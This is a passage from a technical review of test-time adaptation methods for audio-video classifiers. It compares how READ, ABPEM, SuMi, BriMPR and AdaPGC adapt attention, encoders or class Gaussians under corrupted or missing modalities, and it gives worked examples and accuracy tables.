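The study's method, AVReCAP, makes use of this by saving copies of the projections as it adapts, each with the mean and variance of the pixels and spectrograms the model was receiving at the time. When a new batch arrives, AVReCAP finds the copy whose statistics are closest to the batch's. If the match is good enough, it continues from that copy, and otherwise it continues from the current parameters. It still uses READ's loss. With up to 50 saved copies, AVReCAP averaged 62.8% on the video corruptions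 of Kinetics50-C, 13 points above READ. The same loss applied to the same layer can therefore help or harm, depending on how many unsupervised updates accumulate. After all 15 paired corruptions of VGGSound-2C, READ's accuracy on clean clips had fallen by 27.9%, and AVReCAP's by 2.9%.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from CAV-MAE. Mohapatra, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Source-Learned Reliance for Selective Test-Time Adaptation of Multimodal Time Series*, tested READ on wearable sensor data, using four datasets and three networks that fuse their inputs differently. Averaged over the 12 combinations, READ had an F1 score of 0.64, the same as no adaptation, while Tent and EATA had 0.65. They reset the model after every batch, which protected Tent from collapse and gave READ little time to adjust the fusion layer. The test therefore does not show how well READ would perform over a longer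 run.

The same study tried the most direct response to reliability bias, removing any sensor stream that a detector flags as abnormal. Although the networks had been trained to cope with missing streams, removing every flagged stream lowered one network's F1 score from 0.92 to 0.68 on PAMAP2, a dataset of physical activities. The corrupted sensors evidently still provided information that the remaining ones could not replace, so reducing attention to a damaged modality does not always help.

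## Raising cross-attention to match self-attention

In fog, READ moved attention away from the damaged video. Zhao and colleagues' method, ABPEM (attention bootstrapping with principal entropy minimisation), instead makes the clean audio tokens attend more to the foggy frames, to close the attention gap that they blame for poor fusion. "Bootstrapping" here does not mean statistical resampling. ABPEM updates the same queries, keys and values in CAV-MAE's joint layer as READ does. It uses two new losses, one on the raw attention scores and one on the predictions, and keeps READ's class-balancing term.

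### The attention loss

Using the Gaussian summary of each block's raw scores (mean μ, standard deviation σ), ABPEM compares the audio-to-video block (A2V) with the video-to-video block (V2V). The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions match:

**KL(A2V ‖ V2V) = log(σ_V2V/σ_A2V) − ½ + [σ_A2V² + (μ_A2V − μ_V2V)²] / (2σ_V2V²)**

A second term compares video-to-audio scores with audio-to-audio scores in the same way, and the attention loss is the sum of the two.

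If both standard deviations are 1, the only term left is half the squared attention gap. This term is 1.02²/2, or about 0.52, for a gap of 1.02, and about 0.006 for a gap of 0.11. Zhao and colleagues measured these two gaps for video keys in fog, the first without the attention loss and the second with it. For audio keys, the gap fell from 0.98 to 0.23.

The attention loss for a given gap depends heavily on the spread of the scores. With both standard deviations at 8, which would give the scaled scores a standard deviation of 1 in heads of length 64, a gap of 1.02 produces a loss of 0.008. With both at 0.5, the same gap produces a loss of 2.08. ABPEM adds the attention loss to the prediction loss with a fixed weight of 1, so the spread of the self-attention scores determines how strongly the attention loss influences training.

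The loss has to raise cross-attention, not lower self-attention, so ABPEM stops the gradient through the self-attention terms, treating μ_V2V and σ_V2V as constants when it calculates each update. They can still change between updates because the same query and key matrices produce all four blocks, so an update that raises audio-to-video scores can also change video-to-video scores.

Within one clip and one attention head, the mean raw score of a block equals the dot product of the average query and the average key. The gap for video keys is therefore

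**(q̄_V − q̄_A) · k̄_V**

where q̄ and k̄ are averages over a modality's tokens. The gap is the same whether the sound of a bark attends to the dog or to the wall behind it, as long as the averages are the same. Closing it brings the two kinds of query closer together overall but does not by itself match particular sounds to particular parts of the picture.

### Principal entropy

Ordinary entropy includes a term for every class, even the dozens with very low predicted probabilities. Zhao and colleagues found that predicted probabilities were less robust to shift for lower-ranked classes, so they keep only the terms for the k most probable classes, with k set to about 8 of the 50 classes in Kinetics50-C and 30 of the 309 in VGGSound-C.

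Suppose a model gives three classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The full entropy is 0.90, and the principal entropy with k = 2 is 0.67. The table shows the slope of each loss with respect to each class's score before the final softmax. Training lowers scores with a positive slope and raises those with a negative slope.

| Probability | Slope, all three classes | Slope, top two classes |
|---|---|---|
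| 0.6 | −0.23 | −0.15 |
| 0.3 | +0.09 | +0.13 |
| 0.1 | +0.14 | +0.02 |

Full entropy pushes hardest against the least likely class, whereas principal entropy has little effect on that class and sharpens the choice between the first two. Its slope for the least likely class is not exactly zero because the probabilities must still sum to one.

READ's loss, −p log p at its usual threshold, is the same formula with k = 1, so ABPEM's prediction loss lies between READ's and Tent's. The difference matters most for weak predictions. If the top class of 50 has a probability of 0.2 and the others share the rest almost evenly, the slope of the loss with respect to the top class's score is −0.40 with Tent's full entropy, +0.10 with READ's loss and +0.03 with ABPEM's loss at k = 8. ABPEM therefore hardly changes a weak prediction that full entropy would strongly reinforce.

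To test the loss, Zhao and colleagues used the true labels to calculate the gradient that supervised training would produce on corrupted clips. They then measured its cosine similarity to the gradients of full entropy and principal entropy. The principal entropy gradients were generally closer to the supervised ones.

This is good evidence that the average direction improves, but the benefit depends on which class is correct. In the three-class example, dropping the last term raises the similarity from 0.92 to 0.99 if the first class is correct. If the third is correct, the similarity rises from −0.74 to −0.32, so the update is less harmful but still harmful. If the second is correct, the similarity falls from −0.71 to −0.96. Principal entropy should therefore do worst when the correct class is the second most probable.

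Accuracy hardly depends on k within the range tested. Averaged over five corruptions, it was 70.6% at k = 6, 71.0% at k = 8 and 70.9% at k = 10. The range excludes k = 1 and k = 50, which would have compared the loss directly with READ's top-class term and ordinary entropy, respectively.

### Accuracy in the original tests and in re-runs

In Zhao and colleagues' tests, ABPEM averaged 65.0% on Kinetics50-C with corrupted video, against 59.9% without adaptation and 62.5% for READ. The largest gain was on fog, from 46.7% to 65.6%, compared with 57.4% for READ. On the other 14 video corruptions, ABPEM led READ by an average of 2.0 points.

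The method also slows processing only slightly, from 92.4 clips per second without adaptation to 87.3. READ processed 88.2 and Tent 68.5. The attention loss adds little computation because it uses scores that the layer has already calculated.

Later tests by other groups found smaller gains and some losses. Li and Feng re-ran ABPEM on Kinetics50-C with corrupted video, and Huang, Wu and Yang (2026) give figures for the other conditions in *Representation Editing for Multimodal Test-Time Adaptation*. The two papers' figures for the earlier methods on corrupted Kinetics50-C video match exactly, so the first row of the table probably represents a single re-run.

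| Benchmark and corrupted modality | Original: none / READ / ABPEM | Re-run: none / READ / ABPEM |
|---|---|---|
| Kinetics50-C, video | 59.9 / 62.5 / 65.0% | 60.5 / 63.4 / 64.1% |
| Kinetics50-C, audio | 69.3 / 71.1 / 72.5% | 69.4 / 71.5 / 71.4% |
| VGGSound-C, video | 56.0 / 56.9 / 57.5% | 56.2 / 56.7 / 52.4% |
| VGGSound-C, audio | 25.6 / 32.4 / 36.1% | 25.0 / 32.4 / 29.5% |

READ's results are similar in both columns, while ABPEM's lead shrinks or disappears. In fog on Kinetics50-C, Li and Feng measured 57.9% for ABPEM, instead of 65.6%, and 56.3% for READ, which reduces ABPEM's lead from eight points to 1.6.

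The third row is the most worrying for a method that raises attention to damaged input. Here the soundtrack, the more informative modality, was clean. In the re-run, ABPEM scored 3.8 points below the unadapted model, and about six points below it when the video had Gaussian, shot or impulse noise. These drops are consistent with ABPEM shifting attention from the clean soundtrack to the damaged video. But the method from *Partition-Then-Adapt* also fell below the unadapted model in the same comparison, to 53.9%, so the settings may partly explain the results.

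ABPEM did better when both modalities were corrupted. Over all 90 combinations of a video and an audio corruption on Kinetics50-C, Huang and colleagues report 31.8% without adaptation, 35.9% with READ and 39.4% with ABPEM. On VGGSound-C, the corresponding figures were 9.5%, 14.6% and 15.2%. These tests have no undamaged modality to rely on, so a method that tries to combine two poor inputs can help more.

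### Separating the two losses

Zhao and colleagues compared four versions of the method on Kinetics50-C. The first retrains the attention layer with a basic unsupervised objective from Yang and colleagues. The second uses attention bootstrapping, the third adds ordinary entropy to bootstrapping, and the fourth, full ABPEM, replaces ordinary entropy with principal entropy. Accuracy rose substantially from the first version to the second. Ordinary entropy then added little, and principal entropy added more.

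On this evidence, the attention loss accounts for most of the improvement. However, every version with principal entropy also has the attention loss, so the comparison does not show how much principal entropy would improve results alone. If the two losses correct some of the same errors, the comparison attributes that shared improvement entirely to the loss added first.

The attention loss may also limit how far bad predictions shift the query and key matrices. In Yang and colleagues' tests with corrupted video, retraining this layer with ordinary entropy alone was worse than no adaptation, but adding ordinary entropy to attention bootstrapping did no such harm. The class-balancing term could have the same effect as the attention loss, since the entropy-only version lacked both.

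Zhao and colleagues also found that attention bootstrapping made audio and video tokens more similar, which they interpret as better alignment. The encoders are frozen, so the tokens entering the layer cannot have changed. If the loss makes audio and video queries spread their attention in similar ways, both kinds of token receive similar mixtures of values, and their outputs become more similar almost automatically. Better evidence of alignment would be similarity rising more for matching soundtracks and pictures than for mismatched ones.

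### How far ABPEM and READ disagree

READ and ABPEM change attention in opposite directions only for queries from the clean modality. When fog damages the video, both methods increase attention from the video queries to the clean audio. For the audio queries, READ lowers attention to the video, while ABPEM's loss raises it. When the audio is noisy instead, the methods differ on the video queries.

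The table below estimates the sizes of these changes for fog. The READ row is based on the attention weights that Yang and colleagues measured before and after adaptation. The ABPEM row divides the changes in the gaps by 8, the square root of the head length (64), and assumes that the self-attention scores and the spread within each block stayed the same.

| Change in video keys' scaled score, relative to audio keys | Audio queries | Video queries |
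|---|---|---|
| READ | −0.22 | −0.23 |
| ABPEM (estimate) | +0.11 | −0.09 |

READ made video less attractive to both kinds of query by almost the same amount, while ABPEM made the two kinds of query more alike. Applied to the unadapted layer in fog, ABPEM's changes would raise the share of attention that audio queries give to video from 52% to about 55% and lower the video queries' share from 78% to about 76%. Over all 708 queries, video's share would rise by less than two points, whereas READ lowered it by about five.

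The assumption about self-attention matters because the gaps determine only the difference between the two columns, about 0.21. If ABPEM's other losses also lowered every video score by 0.2, the row would be −0.09 and −0.29. Both gaps would be just as small, but every query would attend less to the foggy video, as with READ. A layer can therefore show the effects of both methods at once, and a smaller attention gap does not prove that the damaged modality gained attention.

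Yang and colleagues' attention weights partly support the idea that shift makes each modality favour itself. On clean clips, the ratio of video weight to audio weight was 2.9 times as high for video queries as for audio queries. This factor rose to 3.3 in fog, where READ did not change it, and fell to 2.7 in traffic noise. The rise in fog fits Zhao and colleagues' account, but the fall in traffic noise is the opposite of what it predicts. A loss that assumes shift widens the gap between self-attention and cross-attention may therefore not address the problem in traffic noise.

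READ and AV2C moved attention in opposite directions but did equally well in the Gaussian-noise test by Maharana and colleagues, so it is also unclear how much the direction matters for accuracy.

### Whether self-attention is a good target

Zhao and colleagues anticipate the objection that their loss could increase attention to unreliable input. They suggest that when a modality is damaged, its self-attention scores fall. This would lower the target for cross-attention, so the modality would get less attention than if it were clean. They call this mechanism "conceivable" and do not test it separately.

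The argument can be checked with a small example that has equal numbers of audio and video tokens and a loss that raises every cross-attention score exactly to its target. Every query then gives audio keys the audio-to-audio score and video keys the video-to-video score, so the balance of attention depends only on which of these scores is higher. The table uses scaled scores, with the audio-to-audio score fixed at 1.

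| Video condition | V2V | A2V | V2A | Video's share before: audio / video queries | Share after, all queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0 | 0 | 27% / 73% | 50% |
| Damaged, self-attention falls | 0 | −1 | 0 | 12% / 50% | 27% |
| Damaged, self-attention rises | 2 | −1 | 0 | 12% / 88% | 73% |

The reply works in the second row. Matching more than doubles the audio queries' attention to the damaged video, but average attention to that video across both kinds of query falls from 31% to 27%, well below the 50% that clean video gets. In the third row, however, the average rises from 50% to 73%, and the damaged modality dominates.

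Even in the second row, where the target is low, the clean modality can still end up attending more to the damaged one than before. Whenever the gap is positive, the target is above the current cross-attention score, so the loss pushes that score up. This is likely if, as Zhao and colleagues say, shift widens the gap.

The third row is a real possibility because a high average self-attention score can mean that the tokens are alike rather than informative. Suppose each token's query and key are the same unit vector. The four scores for two tokens are 1, 0, 0 and 1 if their vectors are at right angles, for a mean of 0.5, but the mean rises to 1 if the tokens are identical. Thick fog or a covered lens makes patches more alike, so it could raise the self-attention target while removing the content. Learned query and key matrices could prevent this, but the loss does not require them to.

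A uniform picture would also narrow the spread of the self-attention scores, σ_V2V. Because the loss divides the squared gap by σ_V2V², halving the spread makes the pull on the mean four times as strong. In the worst case, the loss therefore pulls hardest towards a nearly blank frame.

The published attention weights do not show whether self-attention falls with damage. In traffic noise, the mean weight between noisy audio tokens rose slightly, from 0.00077 to 0.00080. This is only weak evidence against the reply, because the raw scores could still have fallen if the audio-to-video scores fell further.

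One could test this directly by measuring the mean raw self-attention score under each of the 21 corruptions and comparing it with the accuracy from the damaged modality alone. If the reply is right, the corruptions that destroy the most information should lower the score the most. Fog, contrast loss and steady background noise would be the most useful cases, since they can make tokens more uniform.

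Zhao and colleagues also argue that once a modality has fully adapted to the shift, its self-attention is better than the cross-attention it receives from the other modality. But ABPEM never adapts the video encoder, and it uses the self-attention target from the first batch.

### Testing whether better fusion causes the gain

A change of about three points in the audio queries' attention seems too small to explain a 19-point accuracy gain in fog, unless a few heads changed much more than average. The entropy and balancing losses also retrain the values, and the attention loss may help mainly by keeping the updates stable.

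The simplest test needs no training. It would add one constant to the unadapted model's scaled scores between audio queries and video keys, and another to those between video queries and video keys, then measure accuracy over a grid of both constants. READ's changes in fog correspond to the point (−0.22, −0.23) and ABPEM's estimated changes to (+0.11, −0.09). If accuracy is higher at ABPEM's point than at (0, 0), that shift in attention helps by itself. If accuracy peaks where both constants are negative, ABPEM's gain must come from something else. Running the grid on both datasets, with each modality damaged in turn, would show whether the best direction depends on which modality is more informative.

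A second test would keep the full training procedure but reverse the attention target, so that the attention loss lowers cross-attention by as much as ABPEM raises it. This loss would have the same weight and still constrain the queries and keys, and the prediction losses would stay the same. If accuracy improved just as much, the benefit would come from constraining the queries and keys, not from bringing the modalities together.

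## Repairing the damaged modality before fusion

READ and ABPEM both retrain CAV-MAE's joint layer and leave its encoders unchanged. Foggy video still passes through eleven layers trained on clear pictures before it reaches the joint layer. Li and Feng argue that READ therefore leaves each modality's distorted features uncorrected, and that this entangles the fused features of different actions. *Two-Level Test-Time Adaptation in Multimodal Learning* (2024) had already similarly objected that adapting only the shared layers neglects the layers specific to each modality.

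### What a fusion layer can correct

The joint layer applies the same query, key and value matrices to both modalities, so any change to these matrices intended for damaged video tokens also affects clean audio tokens. A change inside the video encoder alters only the video tokens.

How much it matters to repair a modality before fusion depends on the damage. Suppose fog lowers one number in every video value by 2. In fog, video gets 52% of the audio queries' attention and 78% of the video queries', so the layer's output falls by 1.04 for audio queries and 1.56 for video queries. Adding 1.18, the average drop, to the shared value bias leaves errors of only +0.14 and −0.38. The joint layer can therefore offset much of a displacement that is the same in every clip. Offsetting the displacement is harder if fog moves a cycling clip one way and a skating clip another. If an early encoder layer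 has mapped both clips to the same vector, no later layer can separate them.

Yang and colleagues' objection to this approach still applies, because repairing an encoder can recover information that survives in an unfamiliar form but not details that the fog hid. A good deal of information seems to survive, judging by the volunteers' results on AVRobustBench and by the accuracy Mohapatra and colleagues lost when they removed every flagged sensor.

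### Choosing which encoder to change

2LTTA, the method in the 2024 paper, updates all the normalisation layers, the self-attention layers in the corrupted modality's encoder, and the block that the modalities share. To address the shift within the corrupted modality, it learns from entropy, weighted separately for each sample. To address the difference in reliability between modalities, it also learns from a loss that rewards varied predictions.

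Updating the corrupted modality's encoder requires knowing which modality is corrupted. A benchmark specifies this, but in deployment the corruption may move from the camera to the microphone and back. *Analytic Continual Test-Time Adaptation for Multi-Modality Corruption* (2024) identifies this alternation and forgetting as difficulties for both READ and 2LTTA.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Selective Adaptation for Uni-Modal Distribution Shift in Multi-Modal Data*, introduce TSA, which has a separate adapter (a small trainable module) for each modality and a router that selects which modality to adapt. They conclude from theory and experiments that a shift in one modality impedes fusion and causes negative transfer in existing methods, meaning that adaptation makes performance worse. This is plausibly because those methods update healthy and damaged parts of the network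 together.

### SuMi: choosing what to learn from

In *Smoothing the Shift*, SuMi updates the same parameters as Tent but adds two filters that select training clips, and a loss that makes the modalities' predictions agree.

The first filter holds back unusual clips until later in the run. It finds the lower and upper quartiles of the encoder features, Q₁ and Q₃, and accepts values between

**Q₁ − 1.5·f·(Q₃ − Q₁)** and **Q₃ + 1.5·f·(Q₃ − Q₁)**

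where f rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the run. If the quartiles are 2 and 4, the accepted range is 2 to 4 at the start, 0.5 to 5.5 halfway through and −1 to 7 at the end. A clip passes if a large enough share of its feature values falls within the range. The idea came from an experiment in which adapting to mildly damaged clips first, and only then to severely damaged ones, worked better than starting with the severe ones. But f depends on the length of the run, which is known on a benchmark and usually unknown in use.

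The second filter is meant to select clips that need both modalities. It keeps a clip if the fused prediction is fairly confident, with an entropy of at most 0.4 log C (1.56 for 50 classes), and the entropies of the two single-modality predictions add up to at least 0.37. The paper's rationale is that a clip that can be classified from one modality alone is of little use for learning to combine them. The second condition doesn't quite match this rationale, because it rejects a clip only when both single-modality predictions are nearly certain. If the audio entropy is 0.05 and the video entropy is 2.0, the audio alone is enough to classify the clip, yet the sum is 2.05 and the clip passes.

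SuMi's third component, the mutual-information loss, uses the class probabilities from audio alone (pₐ), video alone (pᵥ) and both together (p_F):

**L = KL(pₐ ‖ ½(pᵥ + p_F)) + KL(pᵥ ‖ ½(pₐ + p_F))**

Suppose there are two classes and the first is correct. The model gives that class a probability of 0.9 from clean audio, 0.3 from damaged video and 0.8 after fusion. The loss pulls the video prediction towards 0.85, which is useful, but it also pulls the audio prediction towards 0.55. Including the fused prediction reduces this effect, since the audio target would otherwise be 0.3, but the audio prediction still moves towards the video prediction.

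The paper tested the three components on a mixture of Kinetics50-C clips at the highest severity. Half of the clips had one corrupted modality, and the rest had both corrupted, one missing, or one missing and the other corrupted. Accuracy rose from 31.7% with none of the components to 45.1% with the first filter and 52.0% with all three. Most of this rise probably comes from preventing the collapse that plain entropy minimisation causes. The paper's results for the separate conditions suggest that the unadapted model would score about 46% on an even mixture, which would make SuMi's gain over that model closer to six points than twenty.

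### BriMPR, step by step

Unlike READ, Li and Feng's method, BriMPR, freezes the entire original network, including the joint layer, and trains only "prompts" inside the two encoders. A prompt is a set of learned vectors placed before the tokens at the input to a layer. The real tokens attend to these vectors, which changes the layer's output. BriMPR then drops the layer's outputs for the prompt vectors and gives the next layer a new set. It uses 10 vectors of 768 numbers at each of 11 layers in both encoders, so it trains 168,960 parameters, about a tenth as many as READ.

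1. Before deployment, BriMPR runs 32 unlabelled training clips through the network. At every encoder layer, it averages each clip's tokens into one vector and records the mean and standard deviation of each of the 768 numbers across clips.
2. For each test batch, it calculates the same statistics and their distance from the stored ones, **D = average over layers of (‖μ_test − μ_train‖ + ‖σ_test − σ_train‖)**, separately for audio and video. The sum of the two distances is the first loss.
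3. It hides half of the patches in one modality, combines what remains with the complete other modality, and trains the model to match its prediction from the complete clip. It then does the same with the other modality masked.
4. It passes each modality through the joint layer alone and applies a contrastive loss to the resulting audio and video vectors.
5. It adds the three losses and updates the prompts.

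Li and Feng call the method progressive because the later losses refine the alignment from step 2. In practice, all three act together in every update.

As an example of step 2, suppose one feature had a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 in training, and fog changes these to 1 and 0.5. For this feature alone, the distance is 2 + 0.5, or 2.5. Training adjusts the prompts to reduce it. Li and Feng deliberately ignore the correlations between features. A full covariance matrix for 768 features has 295,296 distinct entries, far too many to estimate from a batch of 64 clips. On Kinetics50-C with corrupted video, ordinary matching of means and full covariances reached 61.5%, while BriMPR's simpler loss reached 64.7%. On VGGSound-C with corrupted video, matching means and full covariances reduced accuracy from 56.2% to 48.9%.

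Step 3 gives more weight to the loss computed with the healthier modality masked. The weight is Dᵥ/(Dₐ + Dᵥ) when audio is masked and Dₐ/(Dₐ + Dᵥ) when video is masked. If video's distance Dᵥ is 3 and audio's distance Dₐ is 1, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. Training therefore emphasizes predictions made with half the audio masked, so the model has to rely more on the damaged video. Swapping the two weights gave 65.2% on corrupted video, slightly worse than the 65.6% without this loss.

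BriMPR raised accuracy on corrupted Kinetics50-C video from 60.5% to 65.9%, while READ reached 63.4% in the same set of runs. The statistical matching in step 2 accounts for 4.2 of the 5.4 points gained. On VGGSound-C with corrupted audio, it accounts for 10.1 of the 11.5 points. Most of BriMPR's benefit therefore depends on information about the training data, which READ does not use. This requirement is small, since 32 unlabelled clips are enough, and a developer could publish the statistics with the model. But anyone adapting a model who has neither the statistics nor the data could not use the method.

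BriMPR outperforms READ, but this does not prove that adapting at fusion is too late, because the two methods differ in both the part they train and the signal they learn from. Training the joint layer with BriMPR's matching loss, or the prompts with READ's loss, would separate the two explanations. Li and Feng did compare two sets of parameters inside the network using the same matching loss, and training the prompts worked better than training the normalisation layers on every task.

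Corrupting both modalities tests the argument for repair better, because the fusion layer then has no clean modality to rely on. In this setting, BriMPR scored 40.9% on Kinetics50-C, only 1.5 points above ABPEM. On VGGSound-C it scored 20.7%, 5.5 points above ABPEM, which fits the argument well.

Li and Feng also tested a different transformer, which combines text, video and audio, on a natural shift. They trained it on MOSI and tested it on SIMS, a Chinese sentiment dataset. BriMPR raised accuracy from 46.0% to 58.2%, whereas READ lowered it to 32.4%. When they trained on SIMS and tested on MOSI, none of the methods they tried raised accuracy by as much as one point.

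### AdaPGC: a Gaussian for every class

Li and colleagues combine changes to the encoders, the joint layer and the final scores in AdaPGC. For each complete clip, the model computes three vectors by passing the audio, the video and both together through the joint layer. The same classifier can score all three. AdaPGC also describes where each class lies in each of these three views with a Gaussian distribution, which has a mean μ, a covariance Σ and a prior probability π. The score of a vector z for class c is

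**g_c(z) = −½(z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (z − μ_c) − ½ log|Σ_c| + log π_c**

The first term penalises distance from the class centre, giving it less weight in directions where the class varies a lot. The second penalises widely spread classes, and the third favours common ones.

AdaPGC has no labelled clips to estimate the Gaussians from, so it takes their starting values from the trained classifier. Each class mean is that class's weight vector, each covariance is the identity matrix, and the prior accounts for the classifier's bias. With these values, the Gaussians rank the classes in the same order as the classifier does.

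Each test clip then updates the Gaussians in proportion to its predicted probabilities. A clip with probabilities of 70% for cycling and 30% for skating counts as 0.7 of a cycling clip and 0.3 of a skating clip. The new parameters are a weighted average of the previous parameters and the latest estimate, which keeps the estimates stable. *Multi-modal Test-time Adaptation via Adaptive Probabilistic Gaussian Calibration* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the work, covers only corruption and gives the previous parameters a weight of 0.9.

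At that rate, less than 1% of the initial identity matrix is left after 44 batches. The covariances then depend almost entirely on the test stream, which has about 50 clips per class on Kinetics50 and 45 on VGGSound. The same estimation problem led Li and Feng to drop the correlations between features, but AdaPGC needs at least some of them to handle missing modalities.

AdaPGC adds the fused Gaussian scores to the classifier's scores to make the final prediction. It also uses them as a teacher, with a loss that trains the joint layer's queries, keys and values so that the classifier's probabilities match those from the Gaussians. READ retrains the same parameters, but AdaPGC trains them towards a target based on the layout of the classes, not simply towards greater confidence.

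A third component repairs an encoder. AdaPGC compares the audio and video Gaussian predictions with the fused one, using symmetric KL divergence (the average of the KL divergence in both directions). It treats the modality that disagrees more as the damaged one. If that is the video, the loss for a clip is

**−log [exp(cos(v, a)/0.05) / Σⱼ exp(cos(v, aⱼ)/0.05)]**

where v is the clip's video vector, a is its audio vector, and aⱼ runs over the audio vectors of all complete clips in the batch. The loss is small when the video resembles its own soundtrack more than the others. Dividing by 0.05 makes it sensitive, so a lead of 0.1 in cosine similarity gives the right soundtrack 7.4 times the weight of a rival.

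AdaPGC blocks the gradient through the audio vectors and updates only the normalisation layers of the video encoder. This prevents the healthy modality from moving towards the damaged one, as it does with SuMi's loss. Like other alignment losses, AdaPGC's loss may still weaken information that only the video contains.

The table shows how these components contribute on Kinetics50, with corrupted video and with missing modalities.

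| Components in use | What changes | Corrupted video | Missing inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 60.6% | 64.8% |
| Gaussian scores | Final scores | 63.1% | 65.6% |
| Gaussian teacher | Joint layer | 64.4% | 65.5% |
| One-sided alignment | Flagged encoder | 63.4% | 65.0% |
| Teacher and alignment | Joint layer and encoder | 65.7% | 65.6% |
| Scores and teacher | Final scores and joint layer | 65.7% | 66.1% |
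| All three | All of these | 66.7% | 66.1% |

With corrupted video, encoder repair gained 2.8 points by itself but only 1.0 when added to the other two components. Retraining the joint layer alone gained 3.8 points, so adaptation can still help at that stage. The first component, which adds the Gaussian scores to the output without changing the network's weights, gained 2.5 points, close to the 2.6 that READ gained in its original tests. A gain of this size therefore doesn't require a repaired encoder or different attention.

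### When the fused prediction is wrong

AdaPGC's test for damage assumes that the fused prediction is more reliable than either single-modality prediction. That assumption failed in Yang and colleagues' fog experiments, and correctly identifying the damaged modality matters most in such cases.

In the earlier two-class clip, the correct class has a probability of 0.9 from clean audio and 0.3 from damaged video. The table compares a correct fused prediction with one that the damaged video dominates.

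| Fused probability of the correct class | Audio's divergence | Video's divergence | Modality flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.56 | Video |
| 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.01 | Audio |

In the second case, AdaPGC mistakenly flags the clean soundtrack and trains the audio encoder to resemble the damaged video. This happens because the test measures which modality agrees with the fused prediction, and the modality that dominates fusion will usually agree with that prediction even when it is wrong. *Majorization-Guided Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models under Modality-Specific Shift* (2026) describes a similar risk in entropy minimisation, which can reinforce a corrupted modality that already dominates.

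Li and colleagues report that the test picked the correct modality more than half the time under the different corruptions on both datasets. This is better than guessing, but a test that is right for 60% of clips would still send 40% of the updates to the healthy encoder. Those updates would also affect later clips, which pass through the same normalisation layers. The test also flags one modality in every complete clip, even if both are healthy or both are damaged. The small weight on the alignment loss (0.01, against 1 for the teaching loss) may limit the harm.

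Wrong predictions also distort the Gaussians. Suppose that on one feature cycling clips average 0 and skating clips average 5, and that skating clips supply 40% of the weight in the cycling estimate. The estimated cycling mean is then 2 instead of 0. Xu and colleagues recognise that corruption of one modality also biases the class means and changes the spread within each class. They address this with the one-sided alignment, but the alignment depends on the Gaussian predictions. Under the most harmful corruptions, most of the unadapted model's predictions are wrong, so the estimates start from poor assignments. Wang and colleagues similarly blame the failures under joint shifts on heavily biased predictions, which make reliable samples hard to find.

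The accuracy results show that AdaPGC usually works despite these errors. Reporting its damage test results separately for correct and incorrect fused predictions would show how. BriMPR's distances are an alternative test for damage, because fog changes the statistics of the video features even when the fused prediction is wrong. However, they require training statistics, and a harmless change in the picture can also produce a large distance.

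### Estimating a missing fused representation

If a clip has no video, AdaPGC cannot compute its fused vector, so it estimates one from the audio. From complete clips in the test stream, it learns how the audio and fused vectors vary together within each class. If the two are jointly Gaussian, the expected fused vector for class c is

**ẑ_F = μ_F + Σ_FA Σ_A⁻¹ (z_A − μ_A)**

where all the parameters are those of class c and Σ_FA is the covariance between the fused and audio vectors. The formula starts from the average fused vector for the class. It then adjusts for how far this clip's audio is from the class average.

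Suppose each vector is a single number and every variance is 4. A clip without video has an audio value of 3.

| Class | Audio mean | Fused mean | Covariance | Estimated fused value | Class probability from audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycling | 2 | 5 | 3 | 5 + (3/4)(3 − 2) = 5.75 | 73% |
| Skating | 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 + (2/4)(3 − 6) = −0.5 | 27% |

The probabilities assume equal priors. AdaPGC needs an estimate for every class because the correct class is unknown. It scores each estimate with the fused Gaussians and averages the scores, using the probabilities from audio as weights. The estimate of 5.75 favours cycling by 2.75 on the log scale, and −0.5 favours skating by 3.5. The weighted average favours cycling by 0.73 × 2.75 − 0.27 × 3.5, or about 1.07, which corresponds to a probability of 74%, compared with 73% from audio alone.

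This small change reflects a limit of the method, because the estimate depends only on the audio and cannot add anything the missing video would have shown about this clip. If the joint model were exactly right, averaging over every possible fused value would return the audio-only prediction. AdaPGC can depart from that prediction because it assumes the audio adds no information about the class once the fused vector is known, and because it replaces a range of possible fused values with their mean. In the example, knowing the audio only reduces the fused value's standard deviation for cycling from 2 to 1.3. Any benefit must come from the fused Gaussians describing the classes better than the audio Gaussians do.

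AdaPGC averages the recovered scores and the observed modality's scores with equal weight. Li and colleagues found that this worked better than using the observed modality alone (p = 0.016 across their missing-data tests on Kinetics50). The best weighting varied, and the recovered scores were more useful when only video was missing.

In those tests, 50% to 90% of clips lacked audio, video or one of the two at random. AdaPGC averaged 66.2% on Kinetics50, compared with 64.9% for the unadapted model. On VGGSound its advantage was small, with an average of 48.1% against 47.6%, and when half the clips lacked audio it scored 46.3%, below the unadapted model's 46.7%. The other nine adaptation methods all averaged below the unadapted model on VGGSound. READ did worst when 90% of the VGGSound clips had no sound, scoring 18.0% against the unadapted model's 32.8%.

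The failures resemble Tent's collapse on corrupted audio, where the initial predictions were similarly poor. If complete VGGSound clips keep their usual 63.3% accuracy, the unadapted results imply about 30% accuracy on clips without sound. A developer who controls training can prepare a model for missing inputs, as described earlier, but test-time methods may have to work with an unprepared model.

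AdaPGC's results also depend on a multiplier for the Gaussian scores, which Li and colleagues set to 1 for corrupted inputs and 0.1 for missing ones. The value of 0.1 was the best they tried on the same Kinetics50 tests. A stream that contained both kinds of shift would need a rule for choosing the multiplier.

### How the methods compare

The table shows mean accuracies reported by Li and colleagues. Corruptions are at the highest severity, and the last two columns are averages over 15 missing-data conditions. The table omits 2LTTA, which their comparison does not include.

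| Method | What it updates | Kinetics50-C video | Kinetics50-C audio | VGGSound-C video | VGGSound-C audio | Kinetics50 missing | VGGSound missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 59.9% | 69.3% | 56.0% | 25.6% | 64.9% | 47.6% |
| READ | Joint-layer attention | 62.5% | 71.1% | 56.9% | 32.4% | 64.4% | 44.4% |
| ABPEM | Joint-layer attention | 65.0% | 72.5% | 57.5% | 36.1% | 65.3% | 43.8% |
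| SuMi | Normalisation | 63.9% | 71.9% | 57.3% | 33.2% | 65.0% | 47.3% |
| TSA | Modality adapters | 64.5% | 71.5% | 56.9% | 34.7% | 64.5% | 44.6% |
| BriMPR | Encoder prompts | 65.9% | 72.0% | 57.7% | 36.5% | 64.5% | 45.7% |
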